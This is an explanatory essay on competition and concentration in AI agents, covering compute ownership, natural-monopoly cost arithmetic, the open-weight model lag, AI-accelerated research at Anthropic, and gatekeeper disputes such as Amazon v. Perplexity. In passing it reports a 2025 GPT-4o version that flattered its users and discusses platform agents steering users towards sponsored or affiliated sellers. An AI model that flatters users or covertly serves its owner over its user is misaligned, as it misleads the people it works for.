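Companies use only some of the computing capacity they own for agents. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though the uncertainty ranges are wide. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta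 together probably use less than half. Much of the rest has little to do with agents. Google and Meta, for instance, use a lot of it to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the AI chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Two of the three leading agent developers therefore rent most of their chips, and Anthropic rents some of them from the third, Google.

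### Deals between the layers

An index for a single layer treats the firms in it as independent rivals, though many of them aren't. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI, and all three sell access to Claude through their clouds. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle are partners in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on infrastructure for OpenAI. SpaceX, which bought xAI, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with xAI's.

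The ties extend to the interface. Apple already offered ChatGPT inside its assistant, Siri, when it chose Google as its partner for AI models instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop its own, according to Brookings. Under the deal, Gemini powers Siri. Requests to Siri would then count toward Apple's share of interfaces and Google's share of models.

Combining two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares. If Google controlled Anthropic outright, the index based on Sensor Tower's figures would rise by 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or about 571, from 3,026 to about 3,597. A minority investment doesn't let Google run Anthropic, so the real effect must be smaller. How much smaller depends on voting rights, exclusivity clauses and prices, most of which are in private contracts. The Autorité de la concurrence has asked competition authorities to pay particular attention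 to such investments and partnerships.

These deals can also protect a developer. Google earns money when Anthropic rents its chips and when Anthropic's value rises, so cutting Anthropic off would be expensive for Google. Anthropic can also turn to Amazon. But the same financial interest gives Google a reason to compete less hard with Claude, which would hurt customers even if Google never threatened Anthropic or refused to supply it.

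### Why a high score may not mean power

Some economists would object to inferring power from market shares at all, and Akimitsu draws on two 2019 articles that make this case. Carl Shapiro argued that national or industry-wide figures often don't match any market in which buyers choose, and that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against returning to a discredited method that inferred market power directly from concentration, and wanted economists to study each industry separately.

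The leading firms in the model layer have large market shares, but their positions don't seem secure. The number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight, and each typically kept that position for only a few months. Users can also leave. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that after OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War in early 2026, removals of the ChatGPT app peaked at about 200% above their average, and many of those users appear to have moved to Claude.

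Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper agent work. The French regulator cites a study by the consultancy EY in which an AI response cost 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent would cost an average of $1.20 in 2026. Most of the difference is probably because the agent does much more. Still, the evidence of competition comes mainly from model prices and from people switching chat apps, so we can infer little from it about firms that have already built one company's agents into their own systems.

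The objection is weaker further upstream. Buyers of advanced packaging or lithography machines have few or no substitutes, so it is hard to argue that the market should be defined more broadly. Even there, the index doesn't show how a supplier could use its position. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 2% of the cost adds only about 2%. A supplier of a small but irreplaceable input can do much more damage by refusing to sell than by raising its price.

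A refusal could still take a long time to affect anyone who uses an agent. If ASML stopped selling machines, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and so would the bakery's agent. The shortage would come later, as demand outgrew the supply of new chips. A cloud company could stop the same agent immediately if the agent's developer had no other cloud ready, even though the cloud layer scores only 1,410.

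## Why agent work might concentrate or spread

Shares of the market for AI models have shifted within months, so today's shares are a poor guide to where agent work will end up. Economists' predictions usually start with costs. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a single factory that can make every ping-pong ball the world wants. Building a second factory would be wasteful, and competition would then push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory.

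As a formula, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two separate firms would make.

### How running costs change the advantage of size

Like the factory, an AI model is expensive to train but cheap to use for each task. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and customers want 10 billion tasks done. The average cost per task depends on how many firms share the work and how much inference costs.

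| Who does the work | Average cost if inference is $2 a task | Average cost if inference is $20 a task |
|---|---|---|
| One firm does all 10 billion tasks | $3 | $21 |
| Two firms do 5 billion each | $4 | $22 |
| A small entrant does 1 billion | $12 | $30 |
| A small entrant does 1 billion, with a model that cost $1 billion to train | $3 | $21 |

Splitting the market equally adds $1 to the cost of each task in both columns, because customers have to pay for a second training run. That raises the cost by a third when a task costs $3, but by less than 5% when it costs $21. By the strict definition, both markets are natural monopolies, but in the second, a firm could survive if its customers liked its agent even slightly better. The advantage of scale shrinks as running costs grow, and agents that work through many steps have much higher running costs than chatbots.

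A small entrant that must pay the full cost of training is still at a large disadvantage. Even in the right-hand column, its cost per task is about 40% higher than that of a rival that keeps the other 9 billion tasks. The entrant can match its rival's costs only if it can train a comparable model for much less.

Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI to argue that training costs are small relative to the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, put the cost of inference at perhaps $5 billion, and expect revenue of more than $13 billion for 2025. Training would then be about a sixth of the combined cost, a share between those in the two columns of the example.

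But these figures cover only one training run. A developer also pays for research and failed experiments, and has to train a new model within months. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading developers' losses mainly to investment in research and growth. Spending that a firm must repeat to stay in the market works much like a fixed cost, and a firm with more customers can spread it over more sales.

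### Model makers: scale, scope and cheap imitation

Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so its maker benefits from economies of scope, the savings from supplying several products together. A company can sell the same model for bookkeeping, programming and legal research, and recover the cost of training from all three markets. A rival that trains a model only for bookkeeping has to recover its full training cost from that one market.

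The rival could instead rent a model or download one. Renting replaces the upfront cost of training with a charge for each task, so a new agent company can start with few customers and pay more as it grows. This makes it easy to start selling agents, but it doesn't increase competition among model developers, and the new company depends on a supplier that may sell its own bookkeeping agent.

Competition among model makers depends more on imitation. Goldstein and Salib argue that a company can train a model nearly as good as the best one for a fraction of the cost, for two reasons. First, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching that level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $10 billion model would cost about $1.25 billion to match after two years. Second, performance rises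 slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less on training loses relatively little quality.

Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method for roughly $5 million. They also point out that Vipra and Korinek wrote before DeepSeek's release.

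Prices and new entrants support their case. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's most capable model cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025, while its successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 that August. Prices for the most capable models haven't kept falling, since Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8, though it can do far more. OpenAI and Anthropic also overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017 because it had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computers. Customers also have reason to use more than one model, since one may be better at code and another at mathematics.

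Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* likewise argues that durable market power has not appeared despite several years of investigations by regulators. This is some evidence against an early monopoly in chatbots, but weaker evidence about agents, which have been part of everyday office work for less than a year.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Imitation limits power most when the imitator publishes its weights, since any cloud company can then offer the model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI capabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first such model to reach Kimi's score of 337. The best American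 open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

The lag has not steadily shrunk. By Raschka's figures, the lag on the day an earlier model's weights came out was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. He wasn't fully convinced, and when he repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

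The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on tests of hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months for long tasks and estimated that either an open or a closed model could handle jobs of under eight hours. It also found that an open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of Fable's price. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's average of four months.

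For much delegated work, such as the bakery's invoices, a model that is a few months old may be good enough, because the work doesn't get harder when a better model comes out. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They report that Fireworks, which runs models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

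Fast imitation could leave fewer companies at the frontier. If rivals match a new model after 93 days and prices then fall to the cost of inference, a developer that spent $10 billion on training has to earn about $108 million a day above its running costs to recover the money within those 93 days, which few companies could do. Goldstein and Salib think the present balance between competition and temporary profit may be close to ideal. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that firms innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a new invention for a while. In practice the profits probably last longer than 93 days, because many customers want the best model or find switching troublesome.

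The check on power also depends on companies choosing to publish their model weights. They could stop, or a government could make them stop. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Model makers: data from users

An early lead might also grow through the loop of users, data and better agents that *Agentic Inequality* describes. Goldstein and Salib attribute a version of this argument to the legal scholar Tejas Narechania. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a stronger version for any firm whose agents learn from their own work. Such agents could keep improving by learning from more data than any person could absorb, and the firm could copy each improvement to all of them. Hadfield and Koh contrast this with using data for prediction, such as forecasting demand, where each extra record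 adds less than the one before.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that data from users matters much. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires engineers who can build good practice problems and ways to check the answers. Ordinary conversations contribute little, and training on users' approval can make a model worse, as happened in 2025 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users.

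The argument is more convincing for chatbots than for agents. When an agent orders boxes and they arrive in the wrong size, a developer that is allowed to keep the record gets a realistic problem with a checkable result. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. Even then, the advantage might go to someone other than the developer. A large accounting firm could keep its agents' records private and use them to improve its own agents. Other accountants would then find it harder to match, and the developer that supplied its model would not benefit from the records.

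### Model makers: AI that speeds up AI research

A developer could also use its best model to build the next one faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

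Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

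This could concentrate power by widening an early lead. If a leader that is three months ahead doubles its pace while its rival continues as before, then after a year the leader will have made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the rival 12. The gap will have grown from 3 months' worth of progress to 15. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A lead of a few months would then be worth far more than it is now.

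Rivals can also use AI in their research, and so far they seem to have kept up. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, even though Anthropic had become much faster by then. But if Anthropic now moves twice as fast, it makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six, so a constant lag in days can mean a widening gap in ability.

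The comparison also covers only public models. A leading developer can use a model internally before selling it, and can keep secret the methods that imitators would need. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If such methods account for much of the lead, Goldstein and Salib's assumption that followers can soon catch up is less safe.

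### Firms that use agents: the human limits on size

Bakeries and accounting firms can rent agents by the task, so the cost of training agents doesn't make these businesses natural monopolies. They could still become larger and fewer for other reasons. Hadfield and Koh begin by asking why one big firm doesn't produce everything if a monopoly is so profitable. This is an old puzzle in economics, and the usual answer is that large organisations are hard to run. Managers can't pass on everything they know, employees may shirk, and each layer of bureaucracy adds delays and misunderstandings.

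Hadfield and Koh suggest that many of these limits come from human nature. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a developer can try to design them not to shirk. If this works, a firm could grow much larger before its size became a burden. It could also spread into new industries, since an agent trained for one kind of work may be good at another. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling coordination costs have little effect at first, then suddenly turn an economy of many specialists into one with a few large firms that each span many industries.

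Agents could also make it easier for firms to deal with outsiders. Firms make some things themselves partly because finding a supplier, comparing prices and agreeing terms takes effort, and Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce that effort. The bakery's owner might then have less reason to sell out to a chain with its own purchasing department. Whether firms grow depends on which falls faster, the effort of managing work inside the firm or the effort of buying it from others. There is little evidence on this yet.

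A firm also can't assume that its agents will do what it wants. Hadfield and Koh compare an agent's objective to an incomplete contract, because both leave some situations open. A chain that uses the same agent in a thousand branches may also repeat the same mistake in all of them. Hadfield and Koh also point out that even a very large firm doesn't necessarily have market power if it faces other large firms.

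### Firms that use agents: knowledge that can move to headquarters

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could plan an economy from the centre, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge and can't easily put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the same reasoning to firms. A branch manager who knows that customers buy more rye bread before a holiday should control the ovens, because headquarters can't get that knowledge. AI can now extract much of it from sales records, transcripts and video. The company can then store it centrally and copy it at almost no cost.

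Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model this as a choice between headquarters and local managers. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the return that the manager could obtain without headquarters. There are N branches, and headquarters can process information about K of them. If the knowledge can move, and the branches are alike, central ownership is better whenever

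λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

For example, a chain might have ten bakeries in which each manager could get 20% of the return alone. If headquarters can follow only two bakeries, coordination must multiply the return on effort by more than 6.2 for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, a factor of 1.25 is enough. Central ownership can be better even when the condition fails, but in the model, local ownership is better if the managers' knowledge can't move at all.

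Companies were centralising decisions this way long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, how much to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. Both cases show that central control is practical for routine decisions. But both companies already owned their shops, so the cases are weaker evidence that AI would lead chains to buy out independent owners.

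Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider why decisions might stay local. People are still better at some physical and social tasks, and at rare cases with little data, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink. Some decisions can't wait for a signal to travel to headquarters and back. Laws may require a human professional, and customers may prefer one.

Making knowledge easier to transfer can also favour small firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that if headquarters' expertise becomes easy to transfer, local owners may no longer need headquarters. An independent bakery could rent an agent that forecasts demand and negotiates with suppliers as well as a chain's head office does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central control to win where branches depend heavily on one another, which is more true of a delivery network than of bakeries serving nearby customers.

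### Firms that use agents: small staffs and large fleets

*Agentic Inequality* argues that cheap agents could also help small firms. An owner who couldn't afford a lawyer, a designer and a bookkeeper might be able to pay for agents that do part of each job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee. Such companies would have few staff but large sales or profits, so a rise in their number could mean that more people start businesses while income becomes more concentrated.

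However, access to the same model doesn't make firms equal. *Agentic Inequality* distinguishes the quality of agents from their quantity. A large retailer can run thousands of agents at once to compare suppliers, test prices and look for weaknesses in a contract, while the bakery pays for one. Each additional identical agent adds less, because their answers tend to overlap. The advantage of having more agents lasts longer when a firm can combine different kinds and has skilled people to organise them.

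Concentration could therefore rise among model makers while it falls among their customers, or the reverse. Cheap rented agents might help thousands of small firms compete with large ones while all of them relied on the same three suppliers. Or dozens of companies might offer good models at low prices while a few retailers and banks used those models to take over their industries.

Even strong competition among model makers may leave them with a great deal of power. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies are "immensely powerful" without having a monopoly. In it, world output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. The four companies automate about 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1%. Each company would earn $100 billion a year, roughly what Apple or Google can earn now, and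 customers would pay little more than cost. Yet each company's revenue would equal about 1.5% of world output, a share no company reaches today. A customer that couldn't quickly switch to one of the other three would still be vulnerable if its supplier cut it off.

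## How control of the routing layer works

When a bakery uses an AI agent to find a printer, the company that decides which of forty printers the bakery sees has power over all of them, no matter who trained the model. Economists call a firm a gatekeeper if others must go through it to reach their customers or suppliers. An agent's owner can become a gatekeeper in stages. It gets its agent in front of users, chooses what they see, charges sellers for access, and builds up records that make it hard for anyone to leave.

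In *AI Agents under the DMA*, a report on the EU's Digital Markets Act, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two risks of foreclosure, which means keeping rivals out of a market by controlling something they need. In foreclosure of agents, the company behind an operating system favours its own pre-installed agent, or a partner's, and shuts out the rest. A shop or messaging service can do the same. In foreclosure by agents, the agent has become the gateway, and its owner can keep out sellers and other services.

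A remedy for one risk can make the other worse. A law that forced every shop to admit every agent would protect small agent developers from large shops, but it would also stop shops from refusing a dominant agent, which is their main defence against it.

### Reaching users

The Autorité de la concurrence judges that barriers to entry are lower for agents than for models, but barriers to expansion are higher. A new developer has to win its users one at a time, whereas Microsoft, Google and Meta can put their agents into products that people use every day.

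A rival can often connect to those products, but on worse terms. Companies told the regulator that built-in agents get more direct access to a user's documents, calendar and messages, while outside agents have to work through APIs with usage limits and missing functions. If the bakery keeps its supplier list in Microsoft's office software, Copilot is already built in, but someone must set up a connection for another agent and repair it when the interface changes. Microsoft says it offers competing agents documented APIs and add-ins.

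These complaints come from a consultation with about 40 respondents, some of whom compete with the companies they describe. Default placement also hasn't decided the market so far. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the three largest agent companies, though neither had an operating system or an office suite. OpenAI entered the market early, and Anthropic sold Claude through the large cloud providers. Apple did add ChatGPT to Siri, but according to press reports cited by the Autorité de la concurrence, OpenAI was disappointed by how little exposure Apple's software gave it. The owner of a phone's software can evidently limit an agent's exposure to users even after integrating it.

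Agents also lack the direct network effects that protect a messaging service. People join WhatsApp because their friends use it, but nobody benefits directly from a neighbour's use of ChatGPT. A large user base still helps the provider indirectly by attracting advertisers and makers of add-ons.

### Shutting agents out: WhatsApp and Amazon

The best-documented disputes are about platforms shutting out agents. Meta, which offers Meta AI inside WhatsApp, introduced terms that excluded competing AI assistants from the service. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms, judging that they could limit output, market access or technical development in AI chatbots and so harm consumers. The European Commission opened its own case that month. In June 2026, it ordered Meta to restore free access for rival assistants at least until the Commission's investigation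 ends.

Both orders are interim measures, which authorities use to prevent lasting damage that could occur before a final decision. Neither order settles whether Meta broke the law. The Commission took about six months to act, which is quick for a competition case but slow in a market where the leading model changes every few months.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is about an agent that acts inside a shopper's own account. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when the assistant was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026, a district court temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a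 federal appeals court, first suspended the ban and then threw it out on August 4.

The ruling depended on how the assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian hacking law. An agent that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers could still fall under those laws.

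In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between the two analogies.

They also didn't give agents a right to enter. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, specifically the conditions of use its customers accept. Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an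 unauthorised agent was violating those conditions.

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue. Both motives are plausible. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest printer ink skips sponsored products, so it can cost Amazon advertising revenue even when it brings a sale.

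A shop can block an agent by technical means regardless of what hacking law allows. Zhang and Xu's proposed right to delegate would limit a shop's ability to block agents that meet verifiable requirements.

### Choosing what users see

Foreclosure by agents starts with the small number of sellers they show. A search engine's first page usually has about ten links, and users can go on to the next page. An agent typically shows a handful of offers, and its developer sets the number and the layout. A seller ranked eleventh by a search engine may still get a few visits, but one that the agent leaves out gets none unless the user thinks to ask for more offers.

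A developer that owns a shop, or has a deal with one, could put that shop first, which competition lawyers call self-preferencing. Sellers would find this hard to prove. Many told the Autorité de la concurrence that they can't work out how agents choose, and one asked for a way to contest its ranking. Agent developers say advertising can't affect answers because a separate system handles it, but they did not give the regulator the same assurance about partnerships.

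Agents could also help small sellers. One developer told the regulator that an agent matches offers to a detailed request, so a little-known shop can appear beside a famous one. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, gives ChatGPT access to eligible merchants' products in its catalogue, and the merchants don't have to do anything.

The Autorité de la concurrence tested which websites agents use when people shop. It generated 350 questions automatically and checked them by hand: 100 on electronics, 100 on household appliances, 100 on transport and 50 on hotels. Each of the 200 questions on electronics and appliances had a follow-up asking for priced offers from French retailers. Between May 20 and May 30, 2026, the regulator put all 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini with web search on, and recorded the sites they used.

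| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Site consulted most for first questions | Reddit (306 of 350) | YouTube (68 of 350) |
| Site consulted most for follow-ups | Reddit (171 of 200) | Idealo, a price-comparison site (174 of 200) |
| Different sites used for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different sites used for 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

ChatGPT used Reddit in 171 of the 200 follow-ups, or about 86%. The opinion gives the share as 49%, apparently because it divides 171 by the 350 first questions. But ChatGPT cited Reddit only twice in its answers to first questions and never in the follow-ups, so shoppers could not tell from the citations that it had looked there.

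ChatGPT often searched in English when asked questions in French and relied heavily on English-language review sites, whereas Gemini used more French retailers and review sites. A French retailer's chance of appearing may therefore depend on which agent the shopper uses. Both agents drew on a wide range of sites, with the ten most used making up 24% of ChatGPT's consultations and about 20% of Gemini's.

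Google owns YouTube, and Gemini used it for 19% of first questions, compared with 9% for ChatGPT. Self-preferencing could explain the difference, but so could YouTube's many product reviews. Gemini also rarely used YouTube once the shopper asked for prices. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded the sites that agents used and not the sellers they recommended. The regulator adds that the results aren't statistically significant, and that the apps may behave differently from the APIs it tested.

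### What a seller will pay

Suppose a box maker earns $20 on each order before it pays the agent's owner. Of every 100 buyers who order through the agent, 40 would have found the box maker anyway. It would earn $800 from those 40 if it left the agent, compared with $2,000 minus the fees if it stayed. Staying is worthwhile as long as the fees come to less than $1,200, or $12 an order. If 80 of the buyers would have found it anyway, leaving would still earn it $1,600, so it would pay no more than $4 an order.

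As a formula:

highest acceptable fee = m × (1 − s)

where m is what the seller earns on an order, and s is the share of the agent's buyers who would find the seller without it.

The agent does the same work in both cases, but the fee it can charge depends on buyers' habits. If people get used to asking the agent and stop searching for themselves, s might fall from 80% to 10%. The highest fee would then rise from $4 to $18, even if neither the boxes nor the agent improved.

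A single seller is also in a weaker position than all the sellers together. If all forty printers left the agent, buyers would soon look elsewhere, and perhaps 80% would find their usual printer. If only one printer left, the agent would offer the other 39, and perhaps 40% of that printer's buyers would seek it out. Each printer alone would accept a fee of $12, though the forty together could refuse to pay more than $4. Agreeing to do so might break competition law.

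Many people use several agents, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, partly because basic versions are free and specialised agents suit different tasks. This helps a seller only if the buyer consults more than one agent about the same purchase. If the bakery uses Claude for its accounts and ChatGPT for its orders, the box maker can still reach it only through ChatGPT.

For now, most shops can do without agents, which bring French online shops less than 5% of their traffic. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, a summary of the opinion, forecasts a share of 20% to 25% in 2030, based on estimates by some of the companies consulted. In the first half of 2024, about 48% of traffic came directly and about 39% from unpaid search results. Search engines and price-comparison sites have long stood between shops and customers without ending direct trade. Even a 25% share wouldn't by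 itself justify a high fee, because many of those visitors might have found the shop some other way.

Prices for reaching an agent's users are still unsettled. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by April the price of a thousand views had fallen from $60 to $25. Advertisers who paid by the click paid $3 to $5. At $4 a click, the box maker, which earns $20 on each order, would spend $12 per order if one click in three led to a sale, but $40 if only one in ten did. The fall in prices is some evidence that OpenAI couldn't yet charge whatever it liked, though prices in a test may not last.

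### Who keeps the records

A seller can lose information about its customers as well as the fee. When people browse a shop's own site, the shop learns what they compared and what they almost bought, and uses this to choose its stock and make recommendations. When an agent does the comparing, its developer gets that information and the shop may see little more than the order. If the shop's recommendations get worse, its customers have more reason to start with the agent next time, which in the fee example lowers s and raises the acceptable fee.

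The seller may still keep part of the customer relationship. Under Google's commerce protocol, UCP, the shop currently remains the legal seller and is responsible for the order and the customer. News publishers are in a worse position because a reader who gets the answer from an agent may not need to visit their sites. Agents account for less than 1% of traffic to news sites, compared with roughly 20% from Google's search and news services, according to figures cited by the Autorité de la concurrence.

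Users can also become locked in, when changing agents is more trouble than staying with a worse one. After two years, the bakery's agent may know which boxes fit which cakes, which printer delivers late and how much it can spend without asking the owner. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that a general-purpose agent will be harder to leave than a single website because it learns about its user from everything the user does with it. Businesses that switch must also retrain staff and reconnect their software, and some have contracts that last several years.

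Some developers now help people take this knowledge with them. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that gives new users a prompt to paste into their old agent. The old agent writes out what it knows about them, and they paste the answer into Claude. Gemini has offered something similar in France since May. But the old agent's developer could instruct it to refuse. The tools also don't keep two agents in sync, so they help people who switch completely more than people who want to use both.

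### Who writes the protocols

Shared protocols can weaken gatekeepers by making it cheaper for new agents and shops to connect. Without a common standard, ten agents and 1,000 shops need up to 10,000 separate connections. With a common standard, each company builds one connection, for a total of 1,010. An eleventh agent can then reach all 1,000 shops by building one more.

A dominant company that controlled a protocol could require a payment or identity service that it owns, or design new features around its own agent. Frequent protocol changes alone are enough to burden a small developer. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that MCP changes often and that its connections to remote servers can be unstable. The regulator is concerned about one company controlling a standard, and about new developers having to follow rules they had no part in writing. It wants companies to develop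 commerce standards through open and transparent procedures.

Publishing the code is only a partial safeguard. Anyone can copy an open-source protocol and change it, but the new version helps a shop little if the popular agents can't read it. Shared governance is stronger protection. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Competing protocols also limit what any one owner can demand, but they can split the market, since agents that use one protocol may have trouble reaching a shop that supports only another.

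### Agents that act only for their users

Kapoor and colleagues call an agent a platform agent if a platform company controls it and designs it to serve the company's interests. They contrast it with an agent advocate, which acts only for its user, as a lawyer represents a client. An advocate could run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud, so the user controls its data and can see what it does.

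An advocate would leave the bakery in control of its order history. It could search several marketplaces and switch if it noticed one steering it towards sponsored offers. If most buyers had advocates, more of them would find a good printer whether or not it paid a particular marketplace, so the printer would pay less for access. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an advocate would still need some service to match buyers with sellers. It could also face the same technical block as Muse, since a shop can refuse an agent regardless of whose interests the agent serves.

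Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default. Platform companies already have users and data about how they work, need to recoup the billions they have spent on AI, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, argues that agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. The phrase "same gatekeepers" fits Google, Amazon and Meta better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic, which are newcomers. But a newcomer can still build a platform agent, and Kapoor and colleagues count OpenAI among the companies that want to become platforms.

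The International Center for Law & Economics warns that early intervention can freeze a young market. Rules designed for agents that click through web pages could work badly for later ones, and a start-up has less money than Google to spend on compliance. Court orders that protect an established company can also freeze the market. The Ninth Circuit objected that banning Perplexity's assistant would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

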